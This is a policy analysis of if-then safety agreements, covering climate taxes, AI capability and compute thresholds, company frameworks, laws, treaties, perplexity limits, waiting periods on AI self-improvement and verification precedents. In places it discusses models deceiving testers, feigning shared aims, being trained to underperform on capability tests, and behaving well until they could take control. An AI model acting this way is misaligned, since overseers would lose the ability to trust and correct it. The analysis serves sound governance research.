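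Even an agreed dataset can change its baseline. UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026) puts the tropics 0.19 degrees above average in December 2025, close to the 0.18 of 2007, but UAH now measures from the 1991 to 2020 average, which is warmer than McKitrick's baseline. If a law had referred only to "the anomaly", the tax would have fallen when the baseline moved, without any change in temperature. The same report gives a global warming trend of 0.16 degrees per decade since the end of 1978. If the tropics followed that trend, the tax would rise by $3.20 per decade. That is twice what the sceptics predicted but less than the lowest figure McKitrick took from the IPCC, so after almost five decades of measurements both sides could still say that the record did not refute them.

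Because it is difficult to write every relevant condition into a formula, Aldy (2017) would instead have officials review the tax at regular intervals and use their judgement, possibly alongside an automatic rule. McKitrick's claim that every rival policy is "impervious to new information" is therefore too strong. Officials can take account of El Niño or a faulty satellite, but their discretion also lets both camps contest the tax at every review.

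### Whether the signal comes in time

Emissions warm the air only after a delay, partly because the oceans absorb most of the extra heat. A tax that rises only as the air warms therefore allows emissions that will cause more warming later. McKitrick accepts that some warming has to appear before the tax becomes strict, but argues that the tax would affect decisions much earlier. A company planning a pulp mill cares about the tax 10 or 20 years ahead, so it would have to forecast the climate before building. The government could also auction certificates that exempt the holder from the tax on one tonne of emissions in a chosen future year. Their price would reflect what investors expected, and scientists who thought the market underestimated future warming could buy them.

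How much this helps depends on how much warming investors expect. In 2007, an investor who gave the fast and slow paths in the table equal odds would have expected a tax of about $30 in 2027. One who gave the fast path a 5% chance would have expected about $10 and had little reason to build a cleaner plant. If most investors are sceptics, the policy stays weak until the warming arrives. Investors must also trust future governments to apply the formula, and Murphy doubted that Congress would cut the tax when temperatures fell.

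McKitrick replied to the problem of hidden warming that no policy can use information before it exists. If people knew the IPCC was right, they would prepare for the higher tax, and if they did not know, nobody could choose correctly. His reply leaves out the ordinary case in which people are unsure and buy insurance. His 2011 paper does consider insurance against catastrophe, but sets it aside because the premium would be impractically large and would depend on numbers nobody knows.

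Tying the tax to measured temperature is easier to defend when harm grows gradually. If each extra degree does some damage, a tax that rises late still prevents the damage from later warming. Wiskich defines a tipping point as an irreversible switch to a climate that is more sensitive to further warming. The tax is much less useful against this kind of harm, because no tax could reverse the switch once it showed up in temperature measurements.

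Timing matters just as much for the earlier AI contract, which was worth 50 to the pessimist and 2 to the persuaded optimist. If the trigger fired so late that the constraint cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth instead of a half, the contract would be worth 10 to the pessimist and nothing to the optimist, whose expected protection of 0.5 would equal the expected cost. McKitrick's design can therefore work for AI only if some measurement, such as a test of a model's capabilities, detects the danger while developers and governments can still prevent the harm.

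## How an if-then AI safety obligation is built

A contract between parties who disagree needs other parts besides a good measurement, and Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment shows them by working through one obligation in detail. The danger in its example is a model that can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the skill to make such weapons, and even fewer of those people want to use them, so a widely available adviser would greatly increase the number of possible attackers.

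### From dangerous capability to delay

The trigger in this example is a *capability threshold*, which depends on what a model can do. In Karnofsky's version, a model crosses the threshold if its interactive advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The novice has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

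Companies' definitions also need a baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at meaningful help to novices beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. If the baseline were today's tools, each new model might add only a little to the one before, and none might ever reach the threshold.

Nobody can run the ideal test, because it would involve novices making and releasing real weapons. Researchers can instead give novices laboratory tasks that imitate the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, but such studies are slow and expensive. They can also ask a human expert to play a future model and advise one group by chat while a control group works without an expert. That experiment shows where an adviser helps most, though it doesn't test any existing model. Testers can then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests were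 relatively simple tasks such as answering questions about biology.

Simple tests are easier than the real task, so they are better at ruling danger out than at proving it. A model that cannot answer the questions probably cannot coach a novice, but one that can answer them may still be a poor coach. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, attribute this point to the researcher Luca Righetti, who wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers to step in. A low score can still mislead if better prompts, further training or extra tools would have revealed more ability.

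A safety margin allows for such errors by making the trigger fire before a model reaches the dangerous level. Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, the company would test its models each time their *effective compute*, the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. It aimed for tests that fired at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below the trigger in one round could then grow fourfold before the next and still reach only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

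Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support it. A wider margin reduces the chance of a *missed alarm*, in which the trigger does not fire although the danger is real, but raises the chance of a *false alarm*, in which it fires without a real danger. The optimist expects most alarms to be false.

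Once the trigger fires, the developer in Karnofsky's example may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. Publishing the weights would break the obligation, so the obligation would be especially hard on a company whose business depends on open models.

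Developers differ in how precisely they specify the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids fixed lists, which the company found too rigid, and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. It also acknowledges that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. An optimist will probably find such an argument convincing sooner than a pessimist will, so a flexible standard brings back part of the original disagreement about risk.

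If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause development when tests showed that the trigger was near. Without this duty to delay, a developer whose safeguards were late would only have to try to finish them.

Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has fired and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) reached the title's conclusion by examining which actions the framework demands and which it only encourages or allows. Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to depend eventually on outside auditors and regulation, because voluntary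 promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

The last part is an *escape clause*, a term that releases a party under stated conditions. In Karnofsky's version, a developer may stop complying if someone who is not following the commitments is close to building more capable models. This makes signing less risky for anyone who fears losing to a rival that isn't bound by the commitments, but one such rival can also end the protection they provide.

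### What the optimist concedes at once

In the earlier numerical example, signing was worth 2 to the optimist whom the trigger would persuade. That figure did not include the burden of testing, access and preparation before the trigger fired. If that burden exceeded 2, the optimist would refuse to sign.

Testing requires skilled staff who try to get the most dangerous performance they can out of a model. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions trained for misuse and to repeat the tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic gave up its three-month testing schedule in 2024 because the schedule pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

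Outside testers also need access to models and staff, which exposes trade secrets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations work inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators at all frontier developers. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who see its risk reports with only legally necessary redactions and may publish their disagreements. The optimist loses secrecy even if the trigger never fires, but it may gain credible support for its view if outsiders search thoroughly and find little danger.

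Preparation can be the largest of these burdens, because strong protection against theft takes a long time to build. Anthropic said several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its stricter standard in time.

Suppose preparing early costs 1 unit and saves 10 units of delay if the trigger fires. The optimist, who gives the trigger a 5% chance of firing, expects to save 0.5 units and does not prepare. The pessimist, who gives it a 60% chance, expects to save 6 units and prepares. Their difference in beliefs therefore determines who will be ready, even though the trigger was supposed to make that difference unimportant. An agreement can address this by listing the early measures or by having the pessimist pay for them. OpenAI's framework takes the first approach for AI systems that improve AI, calling for tighter security at a lower threshold, well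 before the higher one that halts development.

### Company frameworks and their escape clauses

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Sixteen companies then promised frameworks of their own. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, which they would set themselves with government input "as appropriate".

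The early frameworks differed in how firmly they committed companies to stopping. OpenAI barred further development of any model whose risk remained above "high" after safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would put development or deployment on hold, "or implement additional protocols". Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

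METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested a narrow escape clause, which Karnofsky reprints. A developer could continue past its limits if it had strong reason to think others were moving ahead with comparably dangerous models and had exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. It would also have to work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

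OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements after confirming that the situation has changed. It would announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. A public release is easier to observe than a rival's plans. But the condition on added risk becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous, because one more source of harmful help adds less risk when others already exist. If several developers adopted this clause, each could relax its safeguards a little in response to the last, and their standards would fall together even though each stayed stricter than the rival it was responding to.

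OpenAI may soon change these terms. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), but OpenAI still applied the 2025 version to a new model in September (*Path to Astra*).

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now says that if a careful developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections could set the pace. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in early December, commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress.

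In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can do so. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

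Neither commitment to delay covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the case pessimists fear most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. The burden of proof has also shifted. A developer that did not know what its rivals were doing would still be bound under METR's wording but not under Anthropic's, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either commitment applies.

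Readers disagree about whether the original idea of if-then commitments allowed an exception for rivals. In comments on the online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some pointed to the promise in Karnofsky's primer to delay "if needed" and thought it odd to read an unstated exception into it. Others replied that the primer also discusses escape clauses. Two parties could sign such a text and later find that they had understood it differently.

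### Laws that require a framework

At least within its territory, a law can bind the rivals that escape clauses are meant to guard against. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Amodei's essay from the same month sets out principles for legislation.

Existing laws mostly leave the capability thresholds to the companies. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) of computation. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties, and must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, but the company can revise the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

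New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The trade publication The Paypers describes New York's in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the European Union, developers can voluntarily follow a code of practice to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

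| Law or code | Who sets the capability thresholds | Notable duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Each developer, in its published framework | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Each developer, in its published framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Each developer, in its framework | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |
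| EU code of practice, from 2025 | Each developer, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office | Continue development or release only if the developer judges the risks acceptable |

The European code comes closest to a full if-then obligation because it includes a duty not to proceed. The state laws require companies to disclose their triggers and hold them accountable for broken promises, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. Under such a law, optimists about AI risk lose little, and the main thing pessimists gain is the power to punish broken promises.

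OpenAI's response suggests that the legal requirements are modest. The company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its older voluntary framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond current legal requirements.

### Treaties and coordinated pauses

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose, would give these decisions to public bodies. It has two triggers. The first is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. The second is a judgement by the institutes that a model poses an unacceptable risk. The states in the treaty would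 then have to make sure that the model's development paused.

The proposal gives no figure for the compute threshold. Earlier proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would start regulation at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and today's leading models exceed all of those thresholds. At any of them, an optimistic state would be subject to audits, inspections and reports from cloud providers from the day the treaty took effect. Only the pause would remain conditional, so the state would concede far more at the outset than a company does under a voluntary framework.

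Under the draft, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause begins when they determine that it does. This leaves open the important case where an institute can reach neither conclusion. National secrecy is a further difficulty, because an institute may be able to examine closely only the models built in its own country. A pessimistic state would then depend on the optimistic state's institute to report that a model built there had met the condition for a pause.

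Scholefield and colleagues consider the treaty effective only if the United States and China both join, so that neither is left as an unbound rival. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a trigger that also applies to rivals. When one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work, and the others are informed and pause related work. All resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a law.

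A pause shared by all developers harms each one less, because nobody falls behind, but it may happen more often. If each of five developers had an independent 5% chance of failing the tests, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would fail. A developer that trusted its own models would still have to worry that another developer's models would trigger a pause. Alaga and Schuett also warn that competitors who agree to pause together may break antitrust law.

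### Triggers that have already fired

Some advocates of a pause ask what a cautious person would have written into an if-then commitment in 2020. Such a commitment would probably have required developers to stop if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since seen both in experiments, and development continued. These advocates therefore call for *retroactive if-then commitments*, under which companies would act as if they had signed in 2020 and pause now, until safety researchers had agreed on precautions and the companies had put them in place.

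Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause covers only releases, while the retroactive commitments would stop development.

The main reply is that triggers written so early would have stopped harmless systems. Anthropic's history supports this. The company's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that showed an early ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic concluded that such abilities did not yet justify those safeguards, though it was judging a rule that bound itself. It turned the trigger into a checkpoint that led only to more tests and faster preparation, and explained that it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some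 threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

A harmless outcome does not by itself show that a trigger was badly chosen. In the earlier example, complying is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe after the trigger fires is above 4%. A trigger that signalled a 5% chance would be worth complying with, even though 95 of every 100 systems it stopped would have done no harm. Critics of a trigger therefore have to show that, when it fired, the risk was too low to make complying worthwhile. That is plausible for early chatbots, which could deceive a tester but do little damage.

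The argument is weaker for current models. OpenAI believes that its Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Deception by a model like that is much stronger evidence of danger than the same behaviour in a chatbot from 2020. A better trigger might require both deceptive behaviour and the ability to cause serious harm. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems comes close, since it combines some capacity for subterfuge with extensive access to sensitive assets.

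## Choosing a trigger that both sides can observe

An agreement could limit risk directly instead of using a trigger. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a law under which outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and no company could run more than, say, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. The group considers this regime the best in principle but hard to run, because the estimates are subjective and companies would press the assessors for low ones. An optimist and a pessimist would also struggle to agree on assessors, because assessors who shared the optimist's views would find every company within the limit, while those who shared the pessimist's might find none.

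Most proposals therefore tie obligations to a quantity that both sides can observe, such as the computation used in training or a test score. The parties can check whether it has passed a threshold without agreeing on the risk. But the quantity is only a rough measure of the danger, and the parties still have to decide where to set the threshold.

### Where to draw the line

In the running example, the constraint costs the optimist 10 and halves a risk that the optimist puts at 1%, which gives it protection worth 2.5. If every path to catastrophe sets off the trigger, the optimist gains by signing as long as it puts the chance of the trigger firing below 25%, because its expected cost is then less than 2.5. If the trigger misses half of the dangerous paths, the protection is worth only 1.25, the limit drops to 12.5%, and the pessimist's gain falls from 50 to 25.

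Lowering the threshold catches more of the danger but makes the trigger fire more often. Suppose the parties consider three thresholds and agree on how much of the danger each would catch.

| Position of the line | Share of dangerous paths caught | Optimist's estimate of the chance of firing | Optimist's gain | Pessimist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 40% | −1.5 | 50 |
| Middle | 80% | 15% | 0.5 | 40 |
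| High | 50% | 5% | 0.75 | 25 |

The pessimist wants the low line and the optimist wants the high one, so their disagreement over risk becomes a disagreement over where to set the line. This is easier to settle, because both sides prefer the middle or the high line to no agreement. However, an optimist that put the overall risk at 0.12% would lose by signing at any of the three lines.

In practice the parties would also disagree about the second column. The optimist has an incentive to claim that a high line catches nearly everything, and nobody can check this before a catastrophe.

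### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Laboratory experiments on climate tipping points suggest that this kind of uncertainty can destroy cooperation. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put students into groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips. Each student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be any value between 100 and 200.

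When the threshold is known, a student whose €1 chip brings the group up to it pays 95 cents, after getting 5 cents back, and saves €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who pays 95. The ten members together would gain €2 from that chip, so the group does best by contributing all 200, but each member does better by holding back. Groups that knew the threshold usually coordinated. Groups facing the wide range set their targets too low, pledged less than those targets required and contributed less than they had pledged.

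With these payoffs, a €1 chip is worth its cost to the contributor only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested ranges narrower and wider than this. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

A later experiment gave some groups an early warning partway through. Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change* reports that placing the threshold between $84 and $156, removing 70% of the uncertainty, did not help significantly, but placing it between $108 and $132, removing 90%, did. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, even a vague threshold is better than none, because people who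 know of some dangerous point contribute more than people who know of none.

Negotiators can set a precise AI trigger, but they cannot choose where the danger begins. A precise trigger lets everyone know when a duty starts and when a penalty applies. It gives a party the students' strong private reason to make the last contribution only if that party also believes that catastrophe lies just beyond the trigger. Unlike the students, the parties to an AI agreement also disagree on the odds.

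### Training compute

Before a training run starts, developers can estimate its total computation from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. A compute threshold can therefore trigger an agreement's obligations before a dangerous model exists.

Existing laws and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set very different thresholds.

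| Rule | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, lower line | 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, upper line | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training is banned |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk and adds duties |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers have transparency and reporting duties |

The group most worried about AI proposes the heaviest consequence, a ban, at one of the lowest thresholds, a hundredth of the computation at which California requires developers to start making disclosures. The draft explains that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the threshold too high could be disastrous. It also notes that some capable models are only slightly above its upper threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An optimist could cite the same model as a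 false alarm, since people have used it widely without a catastrophe.

A distrustful rival can verify compute more easily than anything inside a model. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. Under the draft, governments would trace these chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Outside monitored sites, no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

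Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold. Suppose the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is above the EU's threshold. Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because more developers cross the threshold with models that have become ordinary. An old threshold can therefore produce more missed alarms and more false alarms at once. The draft lets the parties change its thresholds. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, but such research is much harder to monitor than chips.

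Training compute also leaves out the computation spent when people use a model. A model may solve a problem in an hour that it could not solve in a minute, and a company can run thousands of copies in parallel, but the training total stays the same. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a trained model for good answers, is easier to include. California counts it towards the total, and the draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on this later stage of training.

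Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets developers copy some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating its training. A law could count the stronger model's computation toward the new model's total, but inspectors would then have to trace where the training data came from. Limits on the leading developers would still have some effect on those who copy them. The AI Futures Project argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil.

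### Demonstrated capability

Capability thresholds are closer to the danger, but tests of specific dangerous skills are slow and hard to interpret, and Anthropic has reported that its own thresholds were ambiguous. A general score might be simpler. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers calculate it after pretraining, and lower scores have tended to accompany greater ability.

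Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know what they will be. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. An optimist could accept the measurement and still ask why 0.70 is more dangerous than 0.75.

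Companies' scores are also hard to compare, because log-perplexity is averaged over *tokens*, the pieces a model divides text into. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in 16. A model that treats the word as one token scores 2.77, the natural logarithm of 16. A model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one in four, scores 1.39. Their predictions are equally good, but the second model looks much closer to a limit. Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove most of the difference.

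Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some real text. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would have more trouble with a new training method that happened to worsen the score, since the company might have good reasons for using it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research, which requires much more access than counting chips.

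Even an honestly reported pretraining score misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining scores but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly above GPT-4's score could have gone untriggered through all the progress in between.

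In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also keep finding better training methods while they waited. Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress could be stolen or could produce a sudden jump once the limit was lifted. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could improve.

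Pachocki's article has already made the measurement easier to observe. OpenAI published its scores even though they show competitors where it stands, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's.

### Soviet bombs and American seismographs

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prohibit underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They then argued for years about how to interpret the instrument readings. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a negotiator's account, the delegation left the limit to the two countries' leaders and expected something between 100 and 300 kilotons.

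American scientists estimated the yield of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded thousands of miles away. As a rule of thumb, seismic magnitude rises by about 0.75 when the yield increases tenfold, so doubling the yield adds only about 0.23. Anything else that adds 0.23 makes a legal test of 150 kilotons look like an illegal one of 300. Geology could add that much, because the Americans had calibrated their estimates in Nevada, where the rock deep below the test site absorbs more of the waves than the rock below the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan.

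The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the correction for this difference as an excuse, which the Carter administration introduced in 1977 instead of challenging the Soviet Union over tests that seemed to reach about 300 kilotons. Within a year, it says, new tests again appeared to be twice the limit. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that some Soviet tests were likely violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued instead that failing to account properly for geology had led to overestimated yields and incorrect accusations of cheating. Other seismologists found that the seven largest Soviet tests up to 1982 had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a country testing up to the limit.

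To reduce doubts about verification, the treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of some past explosions for calibration, but only after ratification. The Reagan administration refused to ratify until verification improved, which blocked the data exchange that might have resolved those doubts. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

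Parties to an AI agreement could avoid that problem by calibrating their tests before they have anything to accuse each other of. For example, they could run the same tests on the same older models and agree on how to convert each company's scores before either party knows whom the conversion will favour.

### The pace of AI progress

Compute and capability thresholds mark a level that a developer must not pass without taking some required action. A limit on pace restricts how quickly developers can move from one level to the next. The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would do this by legally requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve its successors. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

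Amodei wants to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. At the other extreme, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. Nobody has a precise test for the point between these extremes at which automation becomes dangerous, but a waiting period doesn't need one because it is defined by dates.

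The AI Futures Project suggests a longer wait of perhaps nine months. It argues that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept such a rule because they expect it to have little effect. With a 75-day wait, for example, a developer loses 1.5 days of ordinary progress if the new model would have made research 2% faster, and 75 days if it would have doubled the speed of research. The loss therefore grows with the speed-up that the pessimist fears, without anyone having to decide that a trigger has fired. An optimist who expects much faster research but no harm would still object.

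Auditors could check when a model finished training, but the rest of the rule requires judgement. The wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the rule also needs a measure of capability, and a company might release many small improvements that each seem insignificant. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as improving future models. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so safety researchers can still use the new model. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate capabilities research from safety research, because much research serves both purposes.

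Even a well-enforced wait may not gain much time. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calculates that if six more generations of models remained before humans lost the ability to stop AI, Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain only 84 days in total. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whatever its rivals do.

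Unlike a compute threshold, a waiting period becomes stricter as AI progress speeds up. A 90-day wait keeps researchers about one generation behind if a significantly better model arrives every three months, but about three generations behind if one arrives every month. Companies would press harder for exceptions at the faster pace.

An agreement could instead use an acceleration in progress as its trigger, but measurements of acceleration can differ widely. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen by 0.156 per year since early 2026, about seven times the rate of 0.022 per year in the preceding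 years. At the old rate, OpenAI would take about 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68, and at the new rate less than seven weeks. Only the second measurement would have set off a trigger set at three times the earlier pace.

The two companies may really be progressing at different rates, but the choice of measurement matters too. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data. Anthropic's count of the code its staff produce rose eightfold, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* reports that the company considers lines of code a poor proxy and believes the figure almost certainly overstates the gain. An optimist and a pessimist could each honestly cite a statistic that supports what they already believe.

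### Incidents

An incident trigger fires after something has gone wrong, such as one of the smaller AI-driven disasters that most forecasters expect by 2050. An optimistic party that shares that forecast would expect the trigger to fire eventually, but it may sign the agreement anyway because actual deaths are more persuasive than a test score.

The public can observe the damage, but often only the developer's records show what its model contributed. Near misses may leave no trace outside the company. Amodei wants legislation to make companies disclose serious incidents attributed to their models. But if a report could also trigger a burdensome constraint, the company would have a reason to play down the incident or blame the user. Outside investigators with access to the records would reduce this problem.

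A low number of incidents is also weak evidence of safety. An AI system might behave well until it could take control, and by the first incident it would be too late for the parties to respond. A trigger set at a fixed number of accidents also becomes easier to reach as more people use AI, even if each use becomes safer. The parties could count accidents per user instead, but then total harm could grow with the number of users without setting off the trigger.

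The World Bank's pandemic bonds had an incident trigger with exact, public conditions. The bank sold $320 million of the bonds in 2017. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met the conditions, some or all of their money would go to poor countries. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but only a few died in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds did not pay out.

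The World Bank's pandemic bonds would pay out for a coronavirus only if it had killed at least 2,500 people, including at least 20 in a second country. Twelve weeks also had to have passed since the start of the outbreak, and deaths had to be still increasing. COVID-19 had killed more than 2,500 people in China alone by late February 2020, but the outbreak did not meet all the conditions until 31 March, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. The bonds then provided about $196 million, which the bank divided among 64 countries. The bank later dropped its plans for a second bond issue.

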